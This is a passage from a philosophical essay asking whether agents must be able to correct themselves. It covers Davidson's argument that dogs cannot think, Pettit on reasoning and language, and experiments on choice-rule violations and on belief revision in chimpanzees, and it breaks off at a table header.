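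Fix, in *The Error Condition*, replies that Lavin treats going wrong as a second ability that agents have. A man can trip because he can walk, and a rock or a goldfish can't trip, but tripping isn't another skill of his. Fix therefore thinks a norm applies to our actions only if such errors can happen in them, including errors that don't come from false beliefs, such as turning left when the sergeant shouts "right turn". This answers Lavin's second argument well. Against the first, Fix says that even a perfectly skilled agent can fail because of forces outside her control. I find that less convincing, because a walker knocked over by a tornado hasn't made the kind of mistake Korsgaard had in mind.

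Whether the standard of consistency applies to the warehouse robot depends on which reading is right. It applies on the logical reading, since storing two locations for one crate would violate it, but not on either imperatival reading, because the robot can't store two. On the imperatival readings, the woman who put her passport in two places would be subject to a standard that the robot isn't, and her weeks of inconsistency would be evidence that she is.

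That gives some support to the view that the robot's consistency is too easily achieved to count. But it doesn't support the strong claim, because animals can go wrong too. The rat that presses the lever out of habit for a food it now refuses seems to go wrong just as the strong reading describes, since it has the information it needs and doesn't use it. None of Lavin's readings requires the rat to notice its error.

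### Barking up the wrong tree

Donald Davidson thought that a believer must have some grasp of error. He examined the question using a story that the philosopher Norman Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it runs to the oak, rears up, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm says, very naturally, that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

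Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), argues that the dog has no such thought. He had already lectured on the subject under the title "Why Animals Can't Think". One can set out his argument as four premises.

1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many others.
2. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which means understanding that what it believes may be false.
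3. Any creature with beliefs can be surprised, and being surprised requires the concept of belief.
4. Only a creature that shares a language with others can have the concept of belief.

Dogs have no language, so by the second and fourth premises they have no beliefs. Davidson also thinks that desires and intentions require beliefs, so the dog wouldn't be an intentional agent either. The third premise is his reason for accepting the second.

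### Does the dog know what a tree is?

Davidson defends the first premise by asking what exactly the dog believes. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? There seems to be no way to answer. Davidson adds that nobody can believe that something is a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn.

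The dog probably doesn't believe that trees burn, but it may have other connected beliefs, for example about where cats go and what it can't climb. Bennett suggests that whether an animal's behaviour justifies attributing a thought about trees depends partly on whether we need the concept of a tree to describe the situations in which it behaves that way. If the dog barks the same way at the foot of trees, sheds and fence posts that a cat has climbed, then its thought is about something like "high things that cats climb". We have no exact English word for that, which makes the thought hard to translate but doesn't show that the dog has no thought.

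Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. *Donald Davidson*, a set of university teaching notes, suggests reading Davidson's paper as an explanation and defence of this remark. However, the remark allows that a dog can expect something. It limits what a dog can think, as Bennett does, whereas Davidson concludes that a dog can't think at all.

### Surprise

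Davidson's example of surprise is a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. A bang could startle the man whether or not he believed anything, but he can be surprised about the coin only if he believed it was there. Davidson says that surprise also involves being aware of the contrast between what the man used to believe and what he believes now. The man must therefore think that his earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief.

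This describes adult surprise quite well, but a failed expectation can prompt a simpler response. Suppose the dog takes the cat to be in the oak, but the cat miaows from the maple. The dog pricks up its ears and runs over there. It now takes the cat to be in the maple. Both states are about the cat. The dog doesn't also need a thought about its own earlier state, such as "I was wrong about the oak".

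A common kind of model of animal learning illustrates the same point. Suppose a rat expects a reward worth 10 and gets nothing. The error is 0 − 10 = −10. If the rat's expectation moves by a tenth of the error, the rat will expect 9 next time. The calculation uses the expected and actual rewards, but it doesn't represent the expectation as a belief that turned out to be false.

So a creature can have mistaken beliefs without having the concept of a mistake, just as a baby can have a cold without having the concept of a cold. Davidson could reply that a cold isn't correct or incorrect, whereas to believe something is to take it to be true, and he doubts that a creature can do that with no idea of the difference between true and false. A heat-seeking missile also changes course when the plane turns, and someone who knew nothing about missiles might say it believed that the plane had turned.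 If the missile has no beliefs, the dog's change of direction can't by itself show that the dog has any.

That is a good challenge, but a grasp of error isn't the only possible answer. The moderately trained rat combined what it knew about pressing with its new dislike of the food, and a heat-seeking missile does nothing like that. Someone may still think that the rat's states fall short of belief, but Davidson's argument about surprise doesn't show that they fall short because the rat lacks the concept of error.

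### Language and infants

For the fourth premise, Davidson compares conversation to measuring distance. If I see a hill from only one spot, I may be unable to tell how far away it is, but I can work it out by taking sightings from two. Similarly, two speakers who respond to the same object and to each other can each get the idea of an object that is there whatever either of them thinks.

At most, this shows that sharing a language is enough to give someone the concept of error. Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to prove there is no other way to get the concept, and that he has no idea what another way could be. If apes can judge their own evidence without language, they may get the concept in another way.

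Children are also a difficulty for the second premise. Five-month-old babies, who can't yet talk, look longer at a puppet show when one doll appears where there should be two. This suggests that they expected something else, but hardly that they have thoughts about their own beliefs. Even children who talk may lack such thoughts. In a 1988 study by the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington, children saw a sweet box and then found out that it contained pencils. When asked what they had thought was inside before they opened it, many three-year-olds said pencils. They may have misunderstood the question. But if they really can't think of their own past beliefs as false, Davidson has to say either that they had no belief about the sweets or that the concept of belief is much less demanding.

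Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), turns this into a general objection. She argues that on each way of understanding "concept of belief", evidence about children and animals shows that at least one premise is false. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes its meaning partway through the argument, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. For instance, if having the concept means being able to say that someone's belief was false, a talking three-year-old may have beliefs without it. If it means only being ready for things to turn out differently from how they seemed, a child might have it before learning to talk, and a dog might have it without ever learning to.

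Davidson would probably accept the consequence for babies. He later wrote that we have one vocabulary for mindless nature and another for thought and intentional action, but no good way to describe what comes between them. On this view, we say that the baby "thinks" there are two dolls because we have no better word. This is his strongest reply, because it explains why his conclusion sounds implausible. But someone could accept that our language has this gap and still count the dog and the three-year-old as thinkers, because the gap doesn't determine where we should stop using the vocabulary of thought.

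### Islands of reasons

Hurley thinks there is a middle ground, in which an animal has reasons of its own for acting but can't use them outside a narrow range of situations. Suppose a monkey has seen that A dominates B and that B dominates C. Without ever seeing A and C together, it treats A as dominant over C, and uses this for various purposes. The same monkey might know that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and B more than tree C, but be unable to work out that A has more than C. Hurley offers this as a possibility, not a finding. The monkey would have what she calls an island of practical rationality, but lack the general concepts that would let it recognise the same form of reasoning in both cases.

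Hurley also separates two kinds of mistake that an animal might grasp. An animal could understand that its action is a bad way to get what it wants without understanding that its perceptions are misleading. A monkey that tries one way to open a nut and then another may have understood only the first kind of mistake. She thinks this is enough for intentional agency, so she accepts error correction as sufficient, whereas the strong claim requires self-correction.

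Hurley does require that the animal can make mistakes, and she thinks a thermostat can't. It adjusts what it does to reach a target, but nothing about it determines whether it is pursuing one target wrongly or another correctly. More complicated control would help, such as predicting the results of an action before trying it. So would a history that gives the system a function, because then there is something it is supposed to do, whatever it actually does. She thinks the two together are probably enough. A function alone clearly isn't, since a heart can fail to perform its function without making a mistake.

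If Malcolm's dog leaves the oak as soon as it hears the cat in the maple, and does the same with other cats and other trees, then it was mistaken about where the cat was, and we can say so without supposing that it has the concept of a mistake. This pattern also counts against saying that the dog simply wanted to bark at an oak, as someone might say that the table-top robot wanted to clear the table's edge.

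Hurley admits that her case isn't conclusive, because there is no agreed solution to Wittgenstein's problem about rules. But she points out that the problem is just as hard for people. Suppose someone reasons correctly about who dominates whom but fails to reason the same way about fruit. That person may have broken the rule they were following, or they may have been following a different rule that applies only to social matters. Having general concepts doesn't settle which rule they were following, so it would be unfair to rule out animals for lacking such concepts.

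The ability to criticise our own reasons may change everything people do, and *Transformative Embodied Cognition* defends a view of this kind. It argues that when a person and a dog both leap for a frisbee, the person's ability to give and ask for reasons affects even her unreflective leap, as chocolate baked into a cake changes the whole cake. But it still counts the dog's leap as the same general kind of thing as hers, so even a very deep difference between people and dogs would support only the modest claim.

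Thought plausibly requires the capacity to be wrong, since a state that could never be wrong about where the cat is would hardly be a belief about its location. Malcolm's dog meets this condition when it stands at the foot of the oak, wrong about where the cat is. To show that the dog must also have the concept of error to think, Davidson would need an argument that doesn't already assume the dog's change of direction is something less than a change of mind.

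## A person who notices that her beliefs conflict

Malcolm's dog would leave the oak if it heard the cat in another tree. The woman with the passport gave up a belief only because it conflicted with another she held. Pettit calls revising beliefs in her way reasoning, and he thinks a creature needs language to do it.

### How the correction works

In *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), Pettit distinguishes being rational from reasoning. A reasoner who believes *p* and also believes *q* can ask whether the two are consistent, find that they aren't, and drop the one with less support.

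1. The woman believes that her passport is in the desk drawer (*p*).
2. She also believes that it is in the coat she left at her sister's (*q*).
3. While packing, she asks herself whether *p* and *q* can both be true.
4. She has only one passport, and it can't be in two places, so she concludes that they can't.
5. She compares her grounds. She remembers putting the passport in the drawer in March and slipping it into the coat pocket at the airport in May. The May memory is more recent, so she stops believing *p*.

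She can't work out from step 4 which belief to drop. Gilbert Harman made the general point in *Change in View* (1986) that we can use logic to find out which claims can't be true together, but not to decide what to believe. If she was 90 per cent sure of each location, her confidence added up to 180 per cent, when for two claims that can't both be true it should total at most 100. She could fix this by becoming less sure of the drawer, the coat or both, and only her evidence can give her a reason to choose one of these over the others.

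Her beliefs in steps 1 and 2 are about a passport. The question in step 3 is about *p* and *q* themselves, so to ask it she has to think about propositions as well as believe them. Pettit calls such thoughts "meta-propositional". If Malcolm's dog believes that the cat is in the oak, its belief is about the cat, and nothing the dog does suggests that it also thinks about that proposition. The woman can ask whether two propositions could both be true without thinking of them as her own beliefs, so Pettit's reasoner may not need the concept of belief, which Davidson required.

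The woman has to consider the two claims themselves to treat her puzzlement as a sign that one is false and to ask which has better support. A critic might say that she need only think about the passport: it's in the drawer, so it isn't in the coat, but it is in the coat. Those thoughts would certainly puzzle her, but she wouldn't yet be evaluating the claims.

### Two arguments about language

Pettit says this takes language because a sentence gives her something to attend to. By saying "it's in the drawer", aloud or silently, she can compare that claim with another. O'Madagain notes that Andy Clark and José Luis Bermúdez have similarly proposed that a sentence presents a thought to its thinker. He also describes a well-known objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that a child must already be able to represent what a sentence stands for in order to learn its meaning, so learning sentences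 can't be what first gives her that ability. The objection is strongest against the idea that our ability to think about drawers and coats comes from words. It is less clear that it works against Pettit, because the woman could already think that her passport was in the drawer and needed the sentence only to examine that thought.

Pettit (2025), in *When minds converse*, argues differently. He imagines "humanoids", who are much like us but have no language, and asks what would happen if they acquired a simple one. In an example he gave Sean Carroll, one humanoid asks another, who is standing higher up, what the animal in the distance is. The second looks carefully and says it's a lion. She has informed herself as well as her companion, since she might not have noticed the lion otherwise. Once she has found that answering questions is useful, she can start asking herself questions.

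Disagreement would also lead the humanoids to look for evidence for their beliefs. In O'Madagain's illustration, one hunter says the deer are in the valley and another says they are on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they agree, so each has to produce evidence. A hunter who expects others to challenge her will look for evidence before she speaks, and eventually she will do this even when alone.

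On this account, conversation makes the ability to check one's beliefs useful but doesn't supply the thoughts, so O'Madagain thinks the argument largely avoids Fodor's objection. But the argument can't show that language is necessary because, as he points out, an animal hunting alone would catch more if it checked again whenever the signs of its prey conflicted. Pettit could still be right about how people came to reason, even if other animals came to it differently.

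Pettit doesn't make reasoning a condition of having a mind. McGeer and Pettit, in *The self-regulating mind* (2002), accept that a system with a mind may meet the constraints on having a mind purely because of how its parts work. People meet them partly for that reason too, but they can also represent the constraints as constraints and take steps to meet them more often. So the woman depends on her design, as the table-top robot does, but she also has a second way of staying rational when that design fails.

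### Admitting the fault

Pettit concludes from this second way that an agent that can reason doesn't have to be as consistent as one that can't. Suppose a fault lets the warehouse robot store both bay 3 and bay 5 as the location of crate 12. It sets off for bay 3, turns back towards bay 5, and turns round again. We can no longer say where it takes the crate to be, and asking it won't help.

The woman might behave just as oddly. She might ask her sister to post the coat, then spend the evening emptying the desk. But if her sister says, "You told me it was in the coat," she can reply, "You're right, it can't be in both." Her reply shows that she accepts the standard she has been breaking. That gives her sister a reason to keep treating her as someone with beliefs about the passport, and to expect her to give up one of them soon. For Pettit, a reasoner can behave inconsistently and still be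 an agent, as long as others can get her to acknowledge the fault.

The strong claim makes self-correction an additional requirement for agency. Pettit's account almost reverses this, because self-correction lets a system be less consistent and still count as an agent. A simple agent has only its design to keep it consistent, and it stops being an agent if that design fails badly enough.

There must be a limit to what an admission can excuse. A man might agree every January for twenty years that he can't both save for a house and spend his whole salary, and then spend it all. Each year we can infer less from his admission about what he will do. Block's machine would also admit its faults, though it has no beliefs to correct. So an admission counts only if the speaker has really compared the two attitudes, and if such comparisons at least sometimes change what she does. Most of what she says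 must also be consistent, or nobody could tell that she was admitting anything.

Pettit told Carroll that people make themselves answerable in this way because it leads others to trust them. Suppose a friend asks whether you'll be at the game tonight. If you say "I think I intend to go" and don't turn up, you can claim that you misread your own mind. If you say "I'll be there", you can't use that excuse, because you weren't describing your mind, but you can still say that you changed your mind. If you promise, you can't use either excuse. You then have more to lose by not turning up, so your friend has more reason to rely on you. If you still let her down, she may say, "You could have come," which treats you as someone worth urging again.

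McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares this to chess. If your opponent makes a move that makes no sense, you assume that one of you has made a mistake and sort out together who it was, rather than trying to work out which unusual rules he is following. She thinks we treat each other's beliefs and desires similarly, and that learning to be an ordinary person includes learning to accept correction. This differs from Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer only tries to predict behavior. But McGeer agrees with Dennett that any animal flexible enough to survive will roughly satisfy the norms of rationality, whether or not it has learned to regulate itself by them.

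### Frankfurt, Korsgaard and Anscombe

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt argued instead that the distinctive human ability is to have desires about our own desires. He imagined two drug addicts. The first wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. When it does, he feels defeated by it. The second wants the drug and doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt called someone like this a "wanton", and put animals and very young children in the same group.

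Frankfurt allowed that a wanton might reason very well about how to get the drug, so a wanton could go through all five steps in the passport example. The reluctant addict, however, has noticed a conflict in himself and can't remove it. The ability Frankfurt describes is therefore different from the one Pettit describes. It also defines a person, not an agent, since Frankfurt later gave a spider's walking as an example of action.

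Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. The addict's wish to be free of his craving doesn't gain special authority just by being about another desire. If he needs a third desire to endorse the second, he will need a fourth to endorse the third. Watson suggested instead that the addict values being free of the drug, and that valuing something is different from just wanting it.

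Korsgaard thinks the authority comes from reflection. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. A frightened deer runs, but a frightened woman can notice her fear and ask whether there is anything to run from. Once she has asked, being afraid doesn't settle the question. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard says that other animals are agents too. They even act on principles, because their instincts settle which responses suit which situations, but they don't choose those principles, whereas people have to. So reflective distance is her account of human agency specifically.

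In *Intention*, Anscombe held that someone's action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it. Suppose a man is moving a pump handle up and down. If someone asks why, he can answer that he is filling the tank to poison the people in the house with water he knows someone has contaminated. He can say this without watching himself to find out what he is doing. If someone asks why he is making a clicking noise and he says he hadn't noticed, he isn't making the noise intentionally.

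Anscombe didn't limit intentions to creatures with language. She said that a cat stalks a bird in order to catch it, though the cat can't state its intention. Her question identifies intentional actions in people who can answer it, but doesn't rule out intentions in animals that can't. Even people don't need to correct themselves to answer it. The man at the pump can know exactly what he is doing and why without ever finding a fault in his thinking.

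### Where checking stops

Reflection can't check everything. Lewis Carroll, the author of the *Alice* books, showed why in a short dialogue of 1895, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. His example was from geometry, but the passport will do. The Tortoise accepts two claims:

- (A) The passport is in the coat.
- (B) If the passport is in the coat, it isn't in the drawer.

Achilles expects the Tortoise to accept (Z), that the passport isn't in the drawer. The Tortoise says he won't accept it until he also has a reason to think Z follows. So Achilles adds (C), that if A and B are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise accepts C as well, but now wants to know why he should accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, then Z is true, and they continue like this forever.

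The usual moral is that you can't turn every step of reasoning into another belief. At some point the woman has to go straight from A and B to Z. Pettit accepts that reasoning depends on transitions a person just makes, and that she makes them correctly because of how she is built and what she has learned. This is awkward for the strong claim that states count as beliefs only when their owner has checked how they work together, because then the woman has no beliefs either. A defender can reply that she could check any particular step later, even though she couldn't check them all. That is true, but it means that her thinking is made up largely of moves she hasn't checked, and the defender still counts them as hers.

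Hilary Kornblith raises a related objection in *On Reflection* (2012). Philosophers often turn to reflection because they don't want to trust beliefs that just happen to us. But reflection is also a psychological process that can go wrong, so if unreflective beliefs need a check before we trust them, reflection seems to need one too.

Suppose that 90 of a woman's 100 beliefs are true, and that when she reflects, she doubts 70 per cent of her false beliefs but also 20 per cent of her true ones. If she drops everything she doubts, she loses 7 false beliefs and 18 true ones. Her remaining beliefs are more accurate, with 72 true and 3 false, but she has lost more than twice as many true beliefs as false ones. To know whether this was worth doing, she would need another check to find out how reliable her doubts are.

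Kornblith thinks reflection is often much less reliable than it feels, and an experiment supports him. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Each participant pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. On three of these trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the one they had rejected instead.

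Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent if we include the cases in which they said later that something had seemed wrong. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One participant said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

People evidently can't always tell why they chose something, even when an explanation comes easily. But the experiment is less damaging to Pettit than it looks, because the participants had no reason to expect a trick and most never noticed a conflict to resolve. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interviewer who helped people describe some of their choices in detail. Their first explanations were unreliable, but with that help they did much better, detecting about 80 per cent of the swaps.

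### Is consistency worth having?

Even a perfectly reliable check for consistency might not be worth much. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny asks what reason we have to make our attitudes fit one another, apart from our reasons for each of them. The woman's memory of the airport is a reason to believe that her passport is in the coat, and so a reason not to believe that it is in the drawer. If she responds properly to that reason, the conflict disappears. It seems odd to say that she has a further reason to give up her belief about the drawer because doing so would make her beliefs consistent.

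Kolodny suggests that the demand for consistency seems to have authority because we see it from the point of view of the person whose beliefs conflict. When we tell someone that her beliefs conflict, we draw her attention to what she already takes the evidence to show. If he is right, Pettit's standard of consistency isn't really separate from the standard of evidence.

Checking for conflict can be useful even though consistency has no value of its own. Until the woman compared her two beliefs, she had no idea that either was wrong. She learned from the conflict that at least one was.

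A person is sometimes right to leave a conflict between her beliefs unresolved. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in her book but also admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. She is right to believe each claim and also that at least one is probably false. She could restore consistency by withdrawing all 300 claims or by deciding that she never makes mistakes, but either would be worse than leaving the conflict in place. This suggests that a good reasoner must be able to recognise a conflict and judge whether to resolve it.

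### What people do when someone shows them a conflict

The best evidence on how people handle such conflicts comes from experiments on choice. Many use a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In one version, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and each option pays as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
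| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because D offers a much bigger prize for nearly the same risk. But on tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. On the other 89 tickets, both options in each pair have the same outcome. So if you prefer A to B, it seems you should also prefer C to D. This reasoning relies on the independence axiom, which is roughly the principle that an outcome shared by two options shouldn't affect your choice between them.

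Leonard Savage, the statistician who made this axiom central to decision theory, violated it when he first saw the problem. After thinking about the tickets, he reversed one of his preferences, and in 1954 he wrote of the change, "I have corrected an error." His reversal is a clear example of what Pettit describes, applied to preferences instead of beliefs.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked whether other people would do the same. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they gave 29 students Allais's problem. Those who had broken the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, the others read an argument for breaking it, and all could choose again. Most of those who had broken the axiom kept their choices. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse recently confirmed this in two larger studies.

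The students may have disagreed with the rule rather than refused to correct themselves. Allais thought it reasonable to value certainty, and someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a sure million dollars. A student who considers both arguments and keeps A and D has noticed that her choices conflict with a rule and has decided against the rule. She too has reasoned in Pettit's sense. An experimenter who wants to find out whether people correct their mistakes must first know whether they accept the rule.

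In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about six rules of choice. For each rule, participants could either have a choice made for them according to the rule or make it themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A in a choice between A and C. Participants were also offered the opposite of each rule, which in this case would give her C. Around 85 per cent accepted each of the standard rules, but only about 10 per cent accepted the opposites.

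The participants then chose between lotteries that had tempted people into breaking the rules in earlier research. Accepting a rule didn't help them follow it. They broke accepted rules 30 per cent of the time and rules they hadn't accepted 24 per cent of the time, which wasn't a significant difference. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict on a screen, with the accepted rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Real money depended on what they did at each stage.

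| What participants did about a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made changes that still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

Some people will change their choices to fit any rule they are shown, and the results for the opposite rules give an idea of how many. The gap between 47 and 20 per cent suggests that people often thought their choices had been mistaken. But they left more than a third of the conflicts alone, even after someone had found and explained them. Some may just have been tired. In a version where people had to pay a dollar to make their own choice instead of using a rule, the share of conflicts they left unresolved rose from 33 per cent at their first opportunity to 65 per cent at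 their last.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed these results in January 2026 to account for each person having contributed several conflicts. They found that people corrected their choices significantly more for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases. These were transitivity, which Tversky's Harvard students had broken, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the slime moulds had broken. They found no clear difference for the independence axiom, and neither had Nielsen and Rehbeck in an online experiment with 500 people.

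People may still have seen some of their other violations as mistakes. One of the remaining rules says that if you choose A over B once, you should do so every time. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 79 per cent of conflicts, but so few had accepted its opposite that the researchers had only seven conflicts for comparison. Three of the other rules involve mixing one lottery with another, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to see how they have broken these rules.

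They also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The main result replicated, but the effect was much smaller. On average, people who had accepted the rule and then broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The figure for the same rule in the original laboratory data was 71 per cent. Online participants may pay less attention, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had also suspected.

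Changing a choice to match a rule may not involve much thought. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the independence axiom (36 per cent against 17 per cent). People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. So some people who seemed to correct themselves may have deferred to a rule that looked authoritative, and some who gave up the rule may have thought harder about it.

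### The ability and its use

Nobody knows how often people in the passport case go through all five steps unprompted. In the lottery experiments, the researchers found, displayed and explained the conflict, which left participants only the last step. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both main methods in this field as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". In about a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the experiment, people given this help changed their choices to fit a rule they accepted. The rate without help is presumably lower, though outside experiments people have more time and, when they need a passport, better reasons to try.

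If an agent had to correct herself regularly, many people would barely qualify. The strong claim is plausible only if it requires the ability to correct oneself, not constant use of it. The woman had that ability during the weeks when she held both beliefs, as she showed when she finally compared them. But an agent must have the ability now, unlike a newborn baby, who will need years of learning to acquire it. A reasonable test is whether a person can recognise the conflict once someone points it out, which fits both Pettit's view and the improvement that Petitmengin's interviewer produced.

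But then the defender of the strong claim has to explain how an ability someone isn't using can make a difference to what she is doing. When the woman walks to the café for coffee, she isn't checking her beliefs for conflicts. Her desire for coffee and her belief about the café seem to explain the walk without mentioning what she could do if her beliefs conflicted.

Matthew Boyle offers one answer in *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016). He criticises the idea that a human mind is an animal mind with a power of reflection added. If it were, the woman's belief about the drawer would be the same kind of state as a dog's, and her reflection would have to act on it from outside. After concluding that the belief was false, she would still have to get rid of it, as she might a headache. But in concluding that her passport isn't in the drawer, she stops believing that it is. Boyle infers that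 being able to reason changes what believing is for a person, even when she isn't reflecting.

Someone who holds the additive view has a fairly good reply. A dog's belief changes when the dog gets new evidence, without the dog doing anything further to it. The woman's conclusion that her two beliefs can't both be true could affect her belief about the drawer in the same way. Reflection would then be a new source of evidence for a mind that already responded to evidence. And even if Boyle is right, he has shown only that people's beliefs differ from animals' beliefs. To support the strong claim, he would also have to show that animals' states aren't beliefs at all, and his argument about the woman gives no reason to think that.

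The defender could appeal instead to Frankfurt's driver, who guides his car downhill without touching the controls because he is ready to brake. The woman's readiness to correct her beliefs might likewise be part of what makes the walk to the café her own action. But the moderately trained rat also has a form of this readiness, since it presses less once it has come to dislike the pellet. The woman differs from the rat in that her sister can point out a mistake in her thinking and expect her to do something about it.

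## Chimpanzees that learn their evidence was bad

Nobody can tell a chimpanzee that its thinking is mistaken, but an experimenter can let it discover that a clue it relied on was worthless, and then see whether it changes its mind. If it does so because it recognises that the clue was bad, it has corrected itself without language, though Pettit thinks a creature needs language to reason.

### Two ways to lose a belief

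Philosophers use "defeater" for information that gives someone a reason to drop a belief. An overriding defeater is direct evidence that the belief is false. For example, a man believes his phone is on the dining table, then looks and sees no phone there. An undermining defeater is information that the evidence for a belief is unreliable, which doesn't itself show that the belief is false. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, imagine someone who sees apples in a cupboard and then discovers that somebody put a hallucinogenic pill in her morning coffee. There may well be apples in the cupboard, but she can no longer trust what she saw.

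Anscombe's detective gets an overriding defeater when he looks into the basket, and an undermining one when he realises he is wearing the wrong glasses.

In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) argue that responding to an undermining defeater, which is information that one's evidence was bad, requires a simple form of reflection. Following Korsgaard, they say that someone who reflects on her evidence identifies it as evidence and assesses it.

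1. Suppose an animal has learned that a certain person's pointing is unreliable, and this person now points to the left-hand box.
2. To respond properly, the animal must give the pointing little or no weight.
3. The fact that the person is unreliable has no bearing on where the food is. So the animal can't respond to it in the way it would respond to seeing an empty box.
4. It must therefore pick out the pointing as a piece of evidence and assess it as likely to mislead, which are the two parts of reflection.

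Melis and Monsó contrast this with a thirsty gazelle that thinks a waterhole is safe until she hears a rustle in the bushes. The rustle bears directly on whether a predator is near, so she can change her belief without thinking about evidence. They also require less than Davidson did, because an animal might judge a clue to be misleading without having the concept of belief.

Step 4 is the weak point, because an animal might stop responding to a clue without judging it, just as people stop noticing a car alarm that goes off every night. Melis and Monsó accept that an animal could simply grow tired of a source that keeps disappointing it. They want to see an animal refuse to follow the source the first time it reappears in a new context.

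### Five experiments in Uganda

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with chimps at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. There were five experiments, each with 15 to 23 animals, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. Typically, an experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave the chimp a clue. The chimp chose a box, got a second clue and chose again.

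The first two experiments varied the order of a strong clue and a weak one. Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice* reports that seeing the food was the strongest clue, hearing it rattle was the next strongest, and traces of food were the weakest. If a chimp hears a rattle in the left-hand box, picks that box, and then sees food through a window in the right-hand one, it should switch. If it sees the food first and hears the rattle second, it should keep its first choice. A chimp that always followed the latest clue would switch both times, and one that always stuck to its first choice would never switch.

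The chimps switched significantly more often when the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports χ² = 14.03 for the first of these two experiments and 20.52 for the second, each with 15 chimps. This statistic grows as the results differ more from what we would expect if the order made no difference, and here anything above 3.84 would count as significant by the usual standard.

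Schleihauf and colleagues report that a formal model of rational belief revision predicts this pattern. According to Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking*, the researchers used computer models to check that the chimps were following a rational strategy, not just favouring the latest clue. To show the difference, suppose the odds start even, hearing a rattle multiplies the odds in favour of that box by 4, and seeing the food multiplies them by 20.

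- If the rattle comes first, the odds are 4 to 1 for the left-hand box. The view of the food then makes them 20/4, or 5 to 1, for the right-hand box, and the chimp should switch.
- If the view comes first, the odds are 20 to 1 for the right-hand box. The rattle reduces them to 5 to 1, and the chimp should stay.

The final odds are the same in both orders, whereas a chimp that followed the latest clue would end up at different boxes.

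A machine that stored one number for each kind of clue could pass this test. Jan Engelmann, the paper's senior author, made a similar point in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, where he said that an animal can revise its beliefs without really thinking about the evidence. So the team made the later experiments harder.

In the third experiment, the chimps saw three boxes, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with none. The experimenter removed the box with the strong clue before they could choose. The chimps mostly picked the box with the weak clue, so they had remembered that clue even though a better one had been available. This requires more than following the best clue and ignoring the rest, but a machine that kept a running score for every box would do it too.

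In the fourth experiment, the chimps had a strong clue for one box and a weak clue for the other. The experimenter then gave them another weak clue, either by shaking the weak-clue box again or by letting them hear a second piece of food drop into it. The chimps were more likely to change their minds when they heard the second piece. The repeated rattle carried almost no information, since anyone who had heard the first would expect another. A chimp that only counted sounds would have treated the two clues alike. But there are less impressive possible explanations for the result. Animals often pay less attention to a repeated sound, and a second piece of food also means more food to win.

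The fifth experiment tested undermining defeaters in two versions, each with a control. The conference abstract, which omits the third and fourth experiments, lists this one as the third, with a sample of 22 chimps.

| Version | What the chimp first relied on | What discredited it | What the control showed instead |
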